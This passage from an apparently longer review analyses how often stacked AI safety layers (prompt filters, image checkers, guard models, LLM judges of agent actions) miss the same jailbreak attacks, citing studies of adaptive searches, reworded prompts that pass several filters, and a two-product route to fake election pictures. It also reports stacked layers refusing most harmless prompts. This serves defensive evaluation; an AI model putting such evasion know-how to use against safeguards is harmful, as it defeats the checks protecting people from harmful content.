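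The combined rate is similar on a larger set of prompts. The OpenAI pair of filters let through 32.3% of attacks on a set of 100 prompts and 26.8% on 1,000 prompts from I2P, so an operator can estimate that roughly three in ten such attacks succeed. How much each filter contributes to blocking the rest remains uncertain.

### When a second layer adds nothing

A later experiment, in *Dynamic Defense Profiling Enables Cognitive Jailbreak of Text-to-Image Models* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), put an image checker behind Safe Latent Diffusion, which steers generation away from unsafe content. The attack, run on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 95 sexual prompts, succeeded 89.5% of the time against the built-in checker alone, 55.8% against Safe Latent Diffusion alone and 57.9% against both together.

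The checker with the 89.47% result is a single layer that examines only the picture, but the paper's results table labels it "text-img". The label makes the figure look like the result of a combined text-and-image filter that did no better than the text classifier, for which the table gives 88.42%. The two figures also come from versions of the attack that used different language models. Results for actual combinations appear further down the table.

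When the checker and steering were actually combined, adding the checker had no measurable effect. The attack succeeded on 55 of the 95 prompts with both layers and on 53 with steering alone. With a different language model behind the attack, it succeeded on 44 with both layers and 49 with steering alone. Two of the other filters stopped none of the prompts, so the success rate without defenses must be close to 100%, and the two layers' individual pass rates can be multiplied without correction. If the layers were independent, 47 prompts would have got through with the first language model and 42 with the second. These figures are too close to the observed 55 and 44 to demonstrate a correlation in a sample of 95.

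The checker's weakness could explain this pattern without a shared flaw. On its own, the checker stopped only about a tenth of the attacks. If it had stopped none, attacks would have succeeded against the stack exactly as often as against the steering alone, whatever the steering's weaknesses were.

The result for an older attack in the same table is more informative, because the checker stopped about half of the prompts on its own. The attack succeeded on 49.5% of the prompts against the checker, 35.8% against the steering and 35.8% against both. If the two layers failed independently, 17 prompts would be expected to get past both, but 34 did. These totals give a phi of about 0.75, the highest value possible with those two miss rates.

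Steering may itself cause this overlap by turning explicit pictures into milder ones, which the automatic judge still counts as nudity but which fall below the checker's thresholds. The checker would then work well on the original generator's pictures but let the steered generator's pictures through. Alternatively, the two layers may share a blind spot, and the checker would have missed these prompts even without steering. One way to test this would be to generate pictures from the 34 prompts with steering off and count how many the checker blocks. If it blocks most of them, the overlap comes from the way the layers interact, and lower thresholds might help. If it blocks few, the prompts are hard for both layers.

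These layers also overlap because both define unsafe content with short texts and compare CLIP representations with them. That makes a shared weakness plausible, but the published totals fit both explanations equally well.

### Retries can make independent layers look better than independent

When Yang and colleagues added a text classifier to the checker and the steering, the attack success rate fell to 24.2%, although the text classifier alone had allowed 80.0%. Multiplying the three layers' separate rates gives 39.9%. Together, the layers let through 23 prompts, compared with the 38 expected if they failed independently. With the other language model, they let through 18, compared with an expected 37. Taken at face value, these results mean that the layers miss the same prompts less often than they would if their failures were independent.

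The better explanation is that the attack had many attempts. Each published rate is the chance that a whole search succeeds at least once, so multiplying the layers' rates doesn't give the rate for the pipeline, even when the layers are independent on every attempt. Suppose a prompt filter misses 20% of attempts and an output classifier misses 10%, independently, and an attacker makes 20 attempts per request.

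| Layers switched on | Chance that one attempt gets through | Chance of a success in 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | 20% | 98.8% |
| Classifier | 10% | 87.8% |
| Both | 2% | 33.2% |

Multiplying the two single-layer rates in the last column gives 87%, but the true combined rate is 33%. Someone who treated these as ordinary miss rates would conclude that the layers compensate strongly for each other, although phi on each attempt is exactly 0. The search in this study kept five candidates over ten rounds, so it could make dozens of attempts per prompt.

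This effect protects the operator against an attacker with a limited number of attempts, but it also makes correlation harder to detect. After a long search, two layers with positively correlated misses can still have a joint bypass rate below the product of their individual rates. For VisionFlow, the break-even value of 51% therefore slightly favours a finding of independence, since independent layers facing a persistent attacker should do better than the formula predicts.

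The feedback an attack receives matters as much as the number of attempts. *Red-Teaming Text-to-Image Models via In-Context Experience Replay and Semantic-Preserving Prompt Rewriting* (2024) reports that its search became less effective when Stable Diffusion 1.4's image checker was on, and attributes the drop to how the search learns. The search scores each attempt by the image that comes back, so it learns nothing from an outright refusal. A layer that blocks can therefore appear stronger than one that alters the image, partly because blocking gives this kind of search no feedback. The advantage may disappear against an attack that also learns from refusals.

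Searches also select lucky results, because a prompt counts as successful if it worked once, perhaps with favourable starting noise. When Zhao and colleagues reused the prompts that their attack had produced against the OpenAI pair, the success rate fell from 28.7% to 21.3%. The text-only rate fell from 47.3% to 36.0% and the image-only rate from 30.7% to 24.7%. Because reuse involves no new search, these lower rates are somewhat closer to ordinary miss rates. They give a break-even undefended rate of about 42%. The three configurations that apparently blocked nothing had reuse rates between 31% and 37%, so this comparison doesn't suggest a positive correlation either.

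### Several text filters at one stage

The clearest sign of a shared weakness comes from filters that do the same job. In *Dynamic Optimization and Safety Indicator Injection for Jailbreaking Text-to-Image Models*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) tuned 200 sexual prompts to pass one of three language-model text filters, then tried them on the other two. Between 80.0% and 97.0% also passed those filters.

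| Share of prompts that passed | Tuned against ShieldLM | Tuned against GPT-4.1 | Tuned against DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 as the filter | 83.5% | 80.0% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4.1 as the filter | 97.0% | 97.5% | 95.0% |
| ShieldLM as the filter | 99.0% | 92.5% | 94.0% |

ShieldLM is a 7-billion-parameter model trained for safety judgments, while GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 are general-purpose models from OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek. Of the prompts tuned against ShieldLM, ShieldLM blocked 1%, GPT-4.1 blocked 3% and DeepSeek-V3 blocked 16.5%. The study doesn't report how many prompts passed all three filters, but it must be at least 79.5%, because the three rates add up to 20.5%. An operator who ran all three in a row would stop at most about a fifth of these prompts, even though the attacker had tuned them against only ShieldLM.

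All three filters evidently recognise plainly worded requests fairly well, so they are not simply lenient. Another method in the same study left most of the explicit wording in place, and only 12.5% of its prompts passed ShieldLM, 34.5% passed GPT-4.1 and 7.5% passed DeepSeek-V3. The filters fail together when the wording becomes fluent and indirect, across companies and model sizes.

This may not be entirely a flaw in the filters, since a reader who saw only the reworded text might also consider some of it harmless. The generator still produced pictures close to the original request, with an average CLIP score of 0.276, compared with 0.288 for the unaltered prompts. Part of the problem may be that the reworded text no longer contains enough evidence for a text-only check. Adding a second or third language-model filter wouldn't supply that evidence, but a check on the picture might, because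 the prohibited content is visible again there.

An older text classifier, built on DistilBERT, treated prohibited and harmless prompts alike. It passed 31.0% of the prompts tuned against ShieldLM and 31.1% of harmless literary or indirect descriptions, wrongly flagging the other 68.9%. Its apparent independence from the language models therefore did not make it a useful addition to them.

The transfer table also covers only one stage, so it doesn't show how the failures of a text filter and an image filter overlap. The overlap hardly matters when the text filter's pass rate is this high. ShieldLM let through 99.0% of the prompts, and the strongest image filter in the study let through 75.5% of the pictures, so the share that gets past both must lie between 74.5% and 75.5%, whatever the value of phi. When an adaptive attacker can get nearly every prompt past the text filter, the pipeline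 in effect relies on the image filter alone.

### Failed pictures and ordinary prompts

All these rates depend on whether the generator draws what the request describes. Counting passes can give far more joint misses than counting harmful pictures, as the pipeline that Jin and colleagues tested shows. In this section, VisionFlow's rates and those of Yang and colleagues are based on unsafe pictures, while the transfer table is based on prompts that a filter accepted.

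Zhang and colleagues tested image editing with TwoHamsters, their benchmark of concepts that are harmless separately but harmful together. The open model Qwen-Image avoided the harmful combination in 71% of edits, compared with 23% of text-only requests, which makes editing look far safer. But only 41% of the edits contained both required concepts. Among pictures that did contain both, 30% of the edits and 7% of the text-only results were harmless. Editing was still safer by this measure, but most of its apparent safety came from failing to follow the instruction. If the model gets better at editing, that apparent safety will disappear without any change to the safety layers.

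Failed pictures also raise phi, because every layer appears to succeed when the generator doesn't draw what was requested. The VisionFlow formula removes this effect by dividing by the undefended rate, U, so the absence of that rate is a serious gap.

The TwoHamsters filter test avoids this problem because its harmful cases were all pictures already known to be harmful, so the undefended rate is 100% by construction. Retries don't affect the result either, because no one searched for inputs that would defeat the filters. The test therefore gives the cleanest measurement of the correlation between a text layer and an image layer on the same cases, with a phi of almost exactly 0 between a text classifier and Q16. The published precision figures also support this result. The two filters together raised almost the same number of false alarms as the text classifier alone, as expected if either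 filter could block a case and Q16 rarely flagged a safe one.

This result comes from one pair of filters and an unusual kind of content. On the plainly worded prompts of *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, four filters together let through about four times as much as they would if they failed independently, though the judge's mistakes probably account for part of the excess. Two of the filters checked the text and two checked the picture, so some of the overlap may be between filters at the same stage, as it was among the language-model filters. The published rates don't separate overlap within a stage from overlap between stages, which is the comparison that matters most to an operator deciding whether to add another prompt filter or an output classifier.

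## Direct measurements of correlation in language-model safeguards

Two 2026 studies of language-model safeguards come closer to that comparison because they recorded every layer's verdict on the same cases. Alotaibi and Ahmed (published in August, revised in November) also repeated their attack without safeguards and estimated how hard each harmful request was. Yang's October study of AI agents' actions used a fixed set of cases and no attacker, so retries can't distort the results. The image experiments lack most of these controls, and readers have to guess even the undefended rate for VisionFlow.

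### The closest image measurement

Among image studies, *CuRSE-Bench* (Jang, Son and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to directly measuring correlated filter failures. The benchmark consists of prompts for everyday scenes that look harmless in most of the world but are offensive or threatening in one region, for example because a number on a shirt is a neo-Nazi code. A second set of prompts is openly harmful. The researchers ran part of each set through five open generators, using the same prompt filter for all five and each generator's own image filter. They recorded how many prompts passed each filter and how many passed both.

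For the region-specific prompts, the share that passed both filters was within half a percentage point of the product of their separate pass rates on every generator, as expected if the filters were independent. But the prompt filter blocked too few of these prompts to show whether the filters agree. It passed 98.9% of them, and the percentages fit a sample of 180 prompts with two blocked.

The openly harmful prompts are a little more informative. The percentages fit a sample of 140 prompts, with 11 blocked by the prompt filter. On those figures, phi is between 0.2 and 0.3 for four of the generators and slightly below zero for the fifth. On one version of Stable Diffusion 3.5, each filter blocked 11 prompts, and four prompts were blocked by both, compared with about one expected by chance. This is weak evidence of overlap because all five results use the same prompt verdicts. The study also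 counts a prompt as passing whether or not the picture shows anything harmful, and it doesn't repeat the comparison or measure difficulty.

### Seven safeguards on two open models

Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven layers around two open language models, Vicuna-7B and the chat version of Llama 2 7B. Two are statistical filters that look for improbable or anomalous text in the prompt. Two more are probes, small classifiers that read the model's internal activations, one early in the network and one halfway through. The fifth adds an instruction that encourages the model to refuse. The sixth has the model answer several altered copies of the prompt, checks whether most of the answers are refusals, and returns an answer from the majority. The seventh is a guard model, a separate classifier with 8 billion parameters that checks both the request and the answer.

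The researchers used an automated search to attack each layer separately on 100 harmful requests, and they ran everything three times. They also tested all seven layers on the same 800 prompts, which were the final results of eight searches, one against each layer and one against the undefended model. The table shows the results for Vicuna. The last column comes from 100 harmless prompts written as counterparts to the harmful ones.

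| Layer | Attack success against this layer alone | Blocked, of 800 shared prompts | Phi with the undefended results | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 0 | – | 8% |
| Likelihood filter | 72% | 0 | 1.000 | 8% |
| Anomaly filter | 74% | 7 | 0.981 | 8% |
| Early probe | 75% | 0 | 1.000 | 15% |
| Middle probe | 73% | 30 | 0.942 | 26% |
| Refusal instruction | 75% | 0 | 0.645 | 39% |
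| Vote over altered copies | 65% | 0 | 0.440 | 20% |
| Guard model | 3% | 786 | 0.071 | 26% |

Four of the seven layers had almost no effect on the shared prompts. Two of those four blocked no prompts, and the phi between them was exactly 1.

The likelihood filter blocked every prompt from an older kind of attack that adds a string of odd text, and the middle probe blocked 89% of the harmful requests in their plain wording. But the search found fluent prompts that got past both layers.

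A layer can also block many prompts but change few outcomes. On Llama 2, the middle probe blocked 514 of the 800 shared prompts, but its phi with the undefended results was 0.965 because nearly all of those prompts would have failed anyway. The anomaly filter blocked only 295, many of which would have succeeded, and its phi was 0.520.

### Two runs of the same attack already agree

The search tended to succeed on the same requests each time. Between pairs of runs against undefended Vicuna, phi was 0.66, 0.64 and 0.56, with a mean of 0.62. Inconsistent grading explains little of the remaining disagreement, since two rounds of grading the same answers agreed at 0.93.

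Among the 15 pairs of layers that exclude the guard model, phi ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Five pairs were above 0.62, but none exceeded it by more than 0.026, which is much less than the spread between the repeat runs. The two probes, which read the same network and were trained on the same data, had the highest phi. Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that no pair clearly fails together more than two undefended runs do, but they stress that this doesn't make the layers independent.

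The comparison was unlikely to reveal a shared weakness, though, because five of the six layers left the attack's success rate at about 74%, so attacking each of them was essentially another run against the undefended model. The ten pairs among these five have phi values between 0.58 and 0.65, about what repeat runs would give. The other five pairs each include the vote over altered copies, the only one of the six layers that clearly lowered the success rate. Their phi values are lower, between 0.49 and 0.55. The guard model's pairs are all at or below 0.11, mainly because it let so few attacks through that its results hardly vary.

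Difficulty explained much of the association on Vicuna. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured a request's difficulty by how often the attack succeeded on it with no safety layers. Controlling for difficulty lowered the mean phi of the 15 pairs from 0.585 to 0.171 (71%) on Vicuna, but only from 0.285 to 0.187 (34%) on Llama 2. With a second type of attack, the reduction was 48%. The share due to difficulty evidently depends on the model and the attacker, so engineers can't assume that any of these percentages applies to another pipeline.

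The Llama 2 results are also less reliable, because the attack succeeded on only about 15 of 100 requests and phi between repeat runs varied too widely, from 0.17 to 0.50, to serve as a baseline. The method works best on layers and models that fail fairly often, whereas operators would prefer to use ones that fail less.

### The assembled stack

Alotaibi and Ahmed then attacked the layers as one pipeline. The guard model is so much stronger than the other six layers that it hides their contribution, so they also tested a stack without it. This stack let through 57% of attacks on Vicuna. They had predicted 47% from the separate tests, the share of requests on which the attacks had beaten all six layers one at a time.

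They attribute the gap to interactions between the layers, but chance in the search probably accounts for much of it. Requiring success in several separate searches lowers the prediction even when the layers have no effect. For example, two undefended runs that each succeed on 74% of requests, with a phi of 0.62, would both succeed on only about 67%. For three of the tested pairs, whose layers did almost nothing alone, the separate tests predicted success on 65% to 67% of requests, but the assembled pairs let through 72% to 76%. The practical advice to attack the whole pipeline holds under either explanation.

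If the six layers failed independently, 64% of attacks would be expected to succeed against the full stack. This prediction corrects for the 26% of attacks that failed with no layers, as in the VisionFlow calculation. The observed rate was 57%, slightly better than predicted and somewhat better than the best single layer, which let through 65%. Multiplying the six separate success rates without the correction gives 14%, which would make the layers look far from independent, but that product counts the attacks that failed undefended once for every layer.

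With the guard model included, the seven-layer stack let through 2.3%, compared with 3% for the guard model alone, a difference that chance could easily explain. The added layers had a much larger effect on legitimate users, raising the refusal rate for harmless prompts from 26% with the guard model alone to 83% with the full stack. The stack would have refused 60% if it had refused only the prompts that at least one layer refused by itself.

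No layer refused the other 23 prompts on its own. Two of the layers change what the model generates, one by adding an instruction and the other by altering the prompt. Together they caused new refusals, and they also affected the activations that the probes read. On a second set of 400 harmless prompts, from a benchmark of needless refusals, the stack refused 99.5%, against 90% predicted. Both sets contain prompts that a cautious filter might mistake for harmful ones, so the stack would presumably refuse everyday requests less often.

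The guard model's 3% miss rate also depended on the attack. Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the experiment with an attack in which a language model rewrites the prompt after reading the reply. This attack made about a thirtieth as many attempts and did worse against every other layer, but it got past the guard model 19% of the time. A phi or miss rate measured with one attack may therefore be a poor predictor of the value for another.

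### Rules and judges on agent actions

Yang studied the checks that decide whether an AI agent may carry out an action, such as running a command that deletes files or exposes a password. The data set has 1,119 labelled actions from three collections, and 560 of them should be blocked. One layer is a set of hand-written rules that match patterns in the text. The other four are language models acting as judges, three from Anthropic's Claude family and one from OpenAI.

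The table gives the number of dangerous actions, out of 560, that both layers in a pair missed. The last column is the product of the two miss rates multiplied by 560.

| Pair | Missed by both | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and Claude Opus | 7 | 7.9 |
| Rules and Claude Haiku | 9 | 7.9 |
| Rules and Claude Sonnet | 10 | 12.7 |
| Claude Haiku and Claude Opus | 29 | 6.2 |
| Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet | 43 | 10.0 |
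| Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet | 49 | 10.0 |

Of the dangerous actions, 1.3% got past both the rules and Opus, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. For Haiku and Opus, the figure was 5.2%, compared with an expected 1.1%. Opus missed about 11% of all the dangerous actions and 9% of those the rules missed, but 49% of those Haiku missed, so it was a much weaker second check behind Haiku than its overall miss rate suggests.

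Judges from different companies were still correlated. Yang added a judge from DeepSeek on two of the three collections, and its phi with the other judges was between 0.27 and 0.44, compared with 0.06 for the rules. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), a study of language models that grade other models' answers, found error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39 between two copies of one model that differed only in their random seed. The average between different models was 0.24, which is lower but still far above the zero expected of independent judges.

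Individual miss rates were less stable than this pattern of overlap. When Yang collected the verdicts again with fixed model versions, Sonnet missed 21 dangerous actions instead of 95, mostly because an earlier version of the model had answered the first time. The judges' misses still overlapped with one another but hardly at all with those of the rules.

The results also depend on what counts as a miss. A judge can refer an action for human review instead of allowing or blocking it, and the OpenAI judge did this 47 times on the dangerous actions. Its miss rate is 1.4% if referrals count as catches, as they do in the table, and 9.8% if they count as misses. Switching between these definitions reversed five of Yang's conclusions, but not the contrast between rules and judges. A similar question arises when an image pipeline returns a toned-down picture instead of refusing.

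The measured correlation between rules and judges was near zero, but joint misses were so rare that the data can't rule out a moderate correlation. When either the rules or Haiku misses an action, the odds that the other also misses it could plausibly be anywhere from 0.56 to 2.32 times what they are when the first catches it. Yang reports that a formal test failed to establish independence.

The contrast was also weaker when Yang ran the layers on 558 risky shell commands from another research team. The rules missed 431 of them, and the judges missed between 336 and 407. On a scale from complete overlap to independence, pairs combining the rules with a judge were only a little less than halfway. Pairs of judges were still closer to complete overlap than those pairs, but a different kind of layer helps less when nearly every input is hard for every layer.

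Yang's cases are fixed, but a real attacker can search for inputs that every layer misses. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) report a 71% attack success rate against a language model with classifiers on its input and output. An attack prepared without access to that pipeline succeeded 33% of the time.

### How a more accurate layer can add nothing

Yang also added a set of rules written for cloud computing, which reduced the rule layer's miss rate by a fifth. But the expanded rules and any one of the four judges together missed exactly as many actions as before, because the judge had already caught everything the new rules caught.

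The same thing could happen to the filter and classifier from the earlier example, which miss 200 and 100 of 1,000 harmful requests and jointly miss 56. Suppose an engineer halves the filter's misses to 100, but the classifier was already catching all the requests that the filter newly catches. The pipeline still lets through 56 requests, but phi rises from 0.3 to 0.51 because the classifier also misses a larger share of the filter's remaining misses.

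This is likely when engineers improve a layer on the easier cases, which the other layers tend to catch too. It also means that a less accurate layer can be the better addition. Yang tested a second rule system that missed 86% of the dangerous actions when used alone but caught some that a group of three judges had missed. The cloud rules caught none of the actions the judges missed.

Yang compared two ways of extending each possible group of three judges. Across all four groups, adding the original rules caught 86 dangerous actions that the three judges had missed, while adding the fourth judge caught 22, with requests for review counted as misses. Some actions are counted in more than one group, so these totals are useful only for comparison. The rules' advantage also depended on the material. In one of the three collections, the rules missed 53% of the dangerous actions, and pairing them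 with a judge was no longer reliably better than pairing two judges.

An operator choosing a new layer needs to know how much it catches of what the existing layers miss. Most image benchmarks report only a layer's accuracy on its own, which doesn't measure this.

### What carries over to images

The finding about judges should apply best to pipelines that check the prompt with several language-model filters, because those filters do nearly the same job as Yang's judges on the same kind of input. The image experiments support this, since at least 80% of the prompts tuned against one such filter also passed each of the others. A second language-model filter will therefore probably add less protection than its miss rate suggests, even if another company made it.

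Neither study tests a prompt filter followed by an image check. All of Yang's layers process text, and every layer in Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack works on text or on the model's internal processing of it. Their guard model checks both the request and the answer, but the study treats the two checks as one layer, so even the correlation between an input check and an output check on text remains unknown.

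A text filter and an image classifier plausibly have less correlated failures than two text filters, because they differ in input as well as method. In Yang's main data, the difference in method was apparently enough to bring phi close to zero, even though the rules and judges both read text about the same actions. The rules also had a written description of each action that the judges didn't see, but removing it changed only 2 of the rules' verdicts on the 560 dangerous actions. The near-zero phi between a text classifier and Q16 on harmful combinations of harmless things fits this argument, though it comes from one pair of filters.

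Checking the image as well as the prompt doesn't help when both filters lack the information needed to recognise the content, such as what a symbol means. The clearest example is the set of region-specific scenes from Jang and colleagues, where 96.3% of the prompts passed both filters. In a separate test, a different text moderator, Llama Guard 4, blocked 54.4% of the region-specific prompts, so some layers evidently can recognise part of this content.

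The advantage may also shrink when one model checks both the prompt and the image. The overlap between Yang's judges could come from similar criteria for what is dangerous or from similar difficulty in interpreting the text. A multimodal model would apply the same criteria to prompts and images, but the difficulty in interpretation might disappear once the content is visible. The data don't distinguish these explanations, so they don't justify assuming either that a shared moderation model's two checks have a phi of 0.4 or that the image makes them independent.

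Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, makes a related argument about AI systems that write, defend and test software. In this account, whether two roles are independent depends on the specific pair and the mix of inputs, so the same reviewer may be independent of one programmer and correlated with another. A person who reads a machine's verdict before forming their own is no longer fully independent of it. The same applies to an image monitor that receives the prompt along with the picture.

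Alotaibi and Ahmed's estimates of difficulty don't carry over to image generators. In their study, a request is difficult if the undefended model seldom answers it, which depends largely on the model's own safety training. Many open image generators have little such training and produce most of what they are asked for, so an undefended run would show little variation in difficulty. Difficulty would instead depend mostly on how easily a filter can recognise a case, which an undefended run doesn't measure.

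The false-refusal finding applies only to some kinds of layer. If a prompt filter and an output classifier can only block, the pipeline refuses exactly the harmless requests that at least one of them would refuse alone, given the same prompt and picture. The extra refusals on Vicuna came from layers that changed the generation. Prompt rewriting, steering and concept erasure also change it, so they could cause additional blocks further down the pipeline, for example if a rewritten prompt produces a picture that the classifier flags. The 83% figure reflects a language model's tendency to refuse, and an open image generator has no comparable tendency.

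The controls would be easy to use in an image test. Researchers could fix the starting noise, save each picture, and give the same pictures to every output classifier. Repeating the run with new noise and no layers on would show how much the results agree without them. To test whether the medium matters, researchers could have one multimodal model judge both the prompts and the pictures, then have an unrelated model judge the pictures instead, and compare phi between the two arrangements.

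## Tests and incidents in commercial image products

The company that runs an image product can test whether its safety layers fail together more easily than anyone else, because it can generate a picture even when its filter would have refused the prompt. OpenAI has published the results of one such test, in which the failures of a check on the prompt and a check on the picture were close to independent. Most other evidence about commercial products comes from journalists, policy institutes and security firms, who can usually observe only whether they receive a picture.

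### What OpenAI and Google say they deploy

OpenAI lists much the same safety layers for ChatGPT Images 2.0, released in April 2026, as for Images 2.5. Both include a monitor that checks the image generator's input and the finished picture. The main difference is in the first check on the request, which used text classifiers in Images 2.0 and uses language models in Images 2.5.

Some of OpenAI's safeguards work only after the user has received a picture. For biological hazards, such as an infographic that could help a novice make a toxin, OpenAI uses reasoning models and human reviewers to look for misuse in past conversations, and it suspends some accounts. Watermarks and provenance data help people recognise a picture as AI-generated. These safeguards don't stop the first harmful picture, so they don't affect the joint miss rate.

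Google publishes less about its layers. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026), the model card for the generator also known as Nano Banana 2, lists training-data filtering, training methods such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, written safety policies, and "product-level mitigations such as safety filtering". Most of these shape the model, and only the last is clearly a filter around it. The card compares the generator's picture quality with its rivals' in detail but gives no miss rate for any layer or for the whole product.

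### Joint misses in ChatGPT Images 2.0

OpenAI tested its product on prompts designed to produce prohibited pictures in every category it tracks. An automated grader judged each picture ten times, and the consensus determined whether the picture violated policy. For each violating picture, OpenAI recorded whether the prompt layer and the image layer would each have stopped it. It did this for the standard mode and for the thinking mode, in which the model reasons about the request before drawing. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the published counts.

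| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Judged to violate policy | 685 | 464 |
| Missed by the prompt layer | 156 (22.8%) | 242 (52.2%) |
| Missed by the image layer | 87 (12.7%) | 107 (23.1%) |
| Missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
| Expected joint misses if independent | 19.8 | 55.8 |
| Phi | 0.08 | 0.02 |

In standard mode, the image layer caught 83% of the pictures whose prompts had got past the prompt layer and 89% of the others. This difference is small, and chance alone would produce one this large about one time in 15. In thinking mode there is almost no difference. On Yang's scale, the two layers are equivalent to 1.83 independent layers in standard mode and 1.96 in thinking mode.

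These counts, like the TwoHamsters filter test, cover only pictures already judged harmful and involve no search for ways around the filters, so they avoid the main problems of the VisionFlow experiment. The thinking-mode figures are slightly weaker evidence because OpenAI ran the same prompts more than once to collect enough violating pictures, and pictures from the same prompt are not fully independent.

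The prompts were also fixed in advance, whereas an adaptive attacker would look for the 27 and ignore the other 658. The counts combine all categories, so phi could be near zero even if the two layers overlap strongly on one category, such as political fakes, and complement each other on another, such as nudity.

OpenAI identifies the image layer in this test as its safety reasoning model, but the prompt layer could be the separate text classifiers, the same reasoning model applied to the prompt, or both. If the reasoning model checked both the prompt and the image, the result is encouraging for pipelines that use one moderation model throughout, because it would mean that giving the model the image is enough to make its second check nearly independent of its first. If the text classifiers checked the prompt, the result is less surprising and doesn't show whether one model can make nearly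 independent checks.

### Fewer violating pictures, but no fewer delivered

The comparison between the two modes is more worrying than either phi coefficient. OpenAI trained the thinking model to turn a prohibited request into a safe one where it can, and this evidently works, since only 6.7% of its pictures violated policy, compared with 22.0% in standard mode. Yet the share of all pictures that violated policy and got past both layers was almost the same, at 0.84% in thinking mode and 0.87% in standard mode.

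The two filters missed 58 of the thinking model's 464 violating pictures. They would have missed about 18 if they had performed as well as they did in standard mode. Both filters did worse, and the prompt filter's miss rate more than doubled.

One explanation is that the thinking model's own caution overlaps with the filters. It recognises and makes harmless the obvious requests that the filters would have caught anyway, leaving those that are hard for every safeguard to catch. Yang found the same pattern when a more accurate rule layer caught nothing that the judges had missed. A phi coefficient between the two filters can't reveal this overlap, because the third safeguard is inside the generator.

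Grader error is a more mundane possible explanation. If the grader wrongly labels about 0.8% of all pictures as violations, both filters would correctly pass most of these harmless pictures, and the measured rate of joint misses would be near 0.8% in each mode whatever the generator did. Taking the consensus of ten judgments removes random mistakes but not a consistent misreading of the policy. The grader could also miss real violations, and a prohibited picture that both the monitor and the grader judge harmless is never counted.

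People could settle much of this by looking at the pictures. There are only 85 joint misses in the two modes together.

### Which kinds of content get through

OpenAI published results by category for Images 2.5 but did not repeat the split by layer. The table shows some of these results for GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, one of the two models OpenAI tested. The last column, calculated from the others, is the share of blocked and delivered cases in which the user would have received an unsafe picture.

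| Kind of content | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture delivered | Delivered, as a share of blocked and delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 0.6% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 3.8% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% | 3.7% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% | 4.8% |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 21.9% |
| All categories | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 4.7% |

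The last column only approximates a joint miss rate. Some blocked prompts might have produced safe pictures if they had run, in which case the true miss rates are higher.

Even so, the contrast between sexual content and wrongdoing is large. The percentages fit 193 sexual prompts, with 172 blocked and one unsafe picture delivered, and 245 wrongdoing prompts, with 25 blocked and seven unsafe pictures delivered. Wrongdoing is probably hard to check for at either end of the pipeline because whether a picture assists a crime often depends on what someone does with it, whereas nudity is visible in the picture itself. An operator who relied on the overall 4.7% would underestimate the risk in the wrongdoing category several times over.

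OpenAI also reran Images 2.0 in this test as a baseline, and 1.64% of the prompts led to an unsafe picture reaching the user. That is nearly twice the rate for the same product in April. The prompts or the scoring must have changed, so comparisons between system cards don't reliably show whether a product has become safer. Within the September test, no difference between models in the rate of unsafe pictures delivered was statistically significant. OpenAI has since released Images 2.6, which has its own system card on its *Deployment safety* site.

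### Election pictures from six generators

The Brennan Center for Justice, an American law and policy institute, asked six image generators for fake election material in the spring of 2026 and repeated the requests in October, shortly before the midterm elections. In the spring all six produced fakes, including realistic ballot scenes and a purported government memo, according to EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026). *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) reports real improvement at only one company in the second round.

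OpenAI's ChatGPT occasionally produced realistic fakes in the spring, but in October it consistently answered the election-fraud prompts with cartoons (Abdiaziz Ahmed, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, 2026). Meta AI, by contrast, produced a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April, though some of the text was garbled. Gemini's pictures no longer had a visible watermark, although an invisible one remained. According to EconoTimes, they were also more realistic than before.

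These findings show what an ordinary user can get, but it is hard to infer from them how individual layers behaved. Gemini's filters let fakes through in both rounds, so the loss of the watermark made the fakes more convincing but is not evidence that the filters changed. The Meta AI result comes from a single prompt, which the product refused in one round and fulfilled in the other. A product that always refused this prompt half the time would produce that sequence in a quarter of such tests. Meta may well have changed something, but establishing that would take repeated runs.

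The most informative result is a difference between two versions of ChatGPT. In the first round, the slower version declined to produce a fake Homeland Security memo, offered to add a watermark marking it as fictional, and refused to remove the watermark when asked. The fast version removed it. OpenAI evidently had a rule against the unmarked memo, so the fast version's result was a failure to enforce that rule rather than a disagreement about what should be allowed. By October, the fast version drew a cartoon and the slower version refused.

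The testers also produced a fake by using two companies' products in sequence. They asked Runway, an image and video generator, for a scene of someone tampering with mail ballots. Runway drew ordinary mail instead of ballots, which removed the suggestion of fraud, so a test of Runway's pipeline would count the picture as safe. The testers then gave the picture to Gemini and asked it to replace the mail with ballots, and it did. Gemini had received a harmless picture and a short instruction. The fake came from combining the two, as with the harmless pairs in TwoHamsters, except that here no single company handled the whole request.

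Ahmed concludes that an outright refusal may sometimes be better than a quiet substitution. For the same reason, a measurement that counts toned-down pictures as successes will not detect this route.

NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims in the news, came to a quite different view of OpenAI in the same month. According to the headline of its *Le nouveau générateur d'images d'OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026), OpenAI's new image generator produced pictures spreading false claims about midterm candidates in 80% of cases. Both findings could be right, because a pipeline can have a strong defence against one kind of election fake and almost none against another. NewsGuard's requests concerned candidates, while the Brennan Center's examples are mostly about ballots, voter rolls and official documents. The two organisations also may not have tested the same version of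 the generator.

### One prompt, two companies' products

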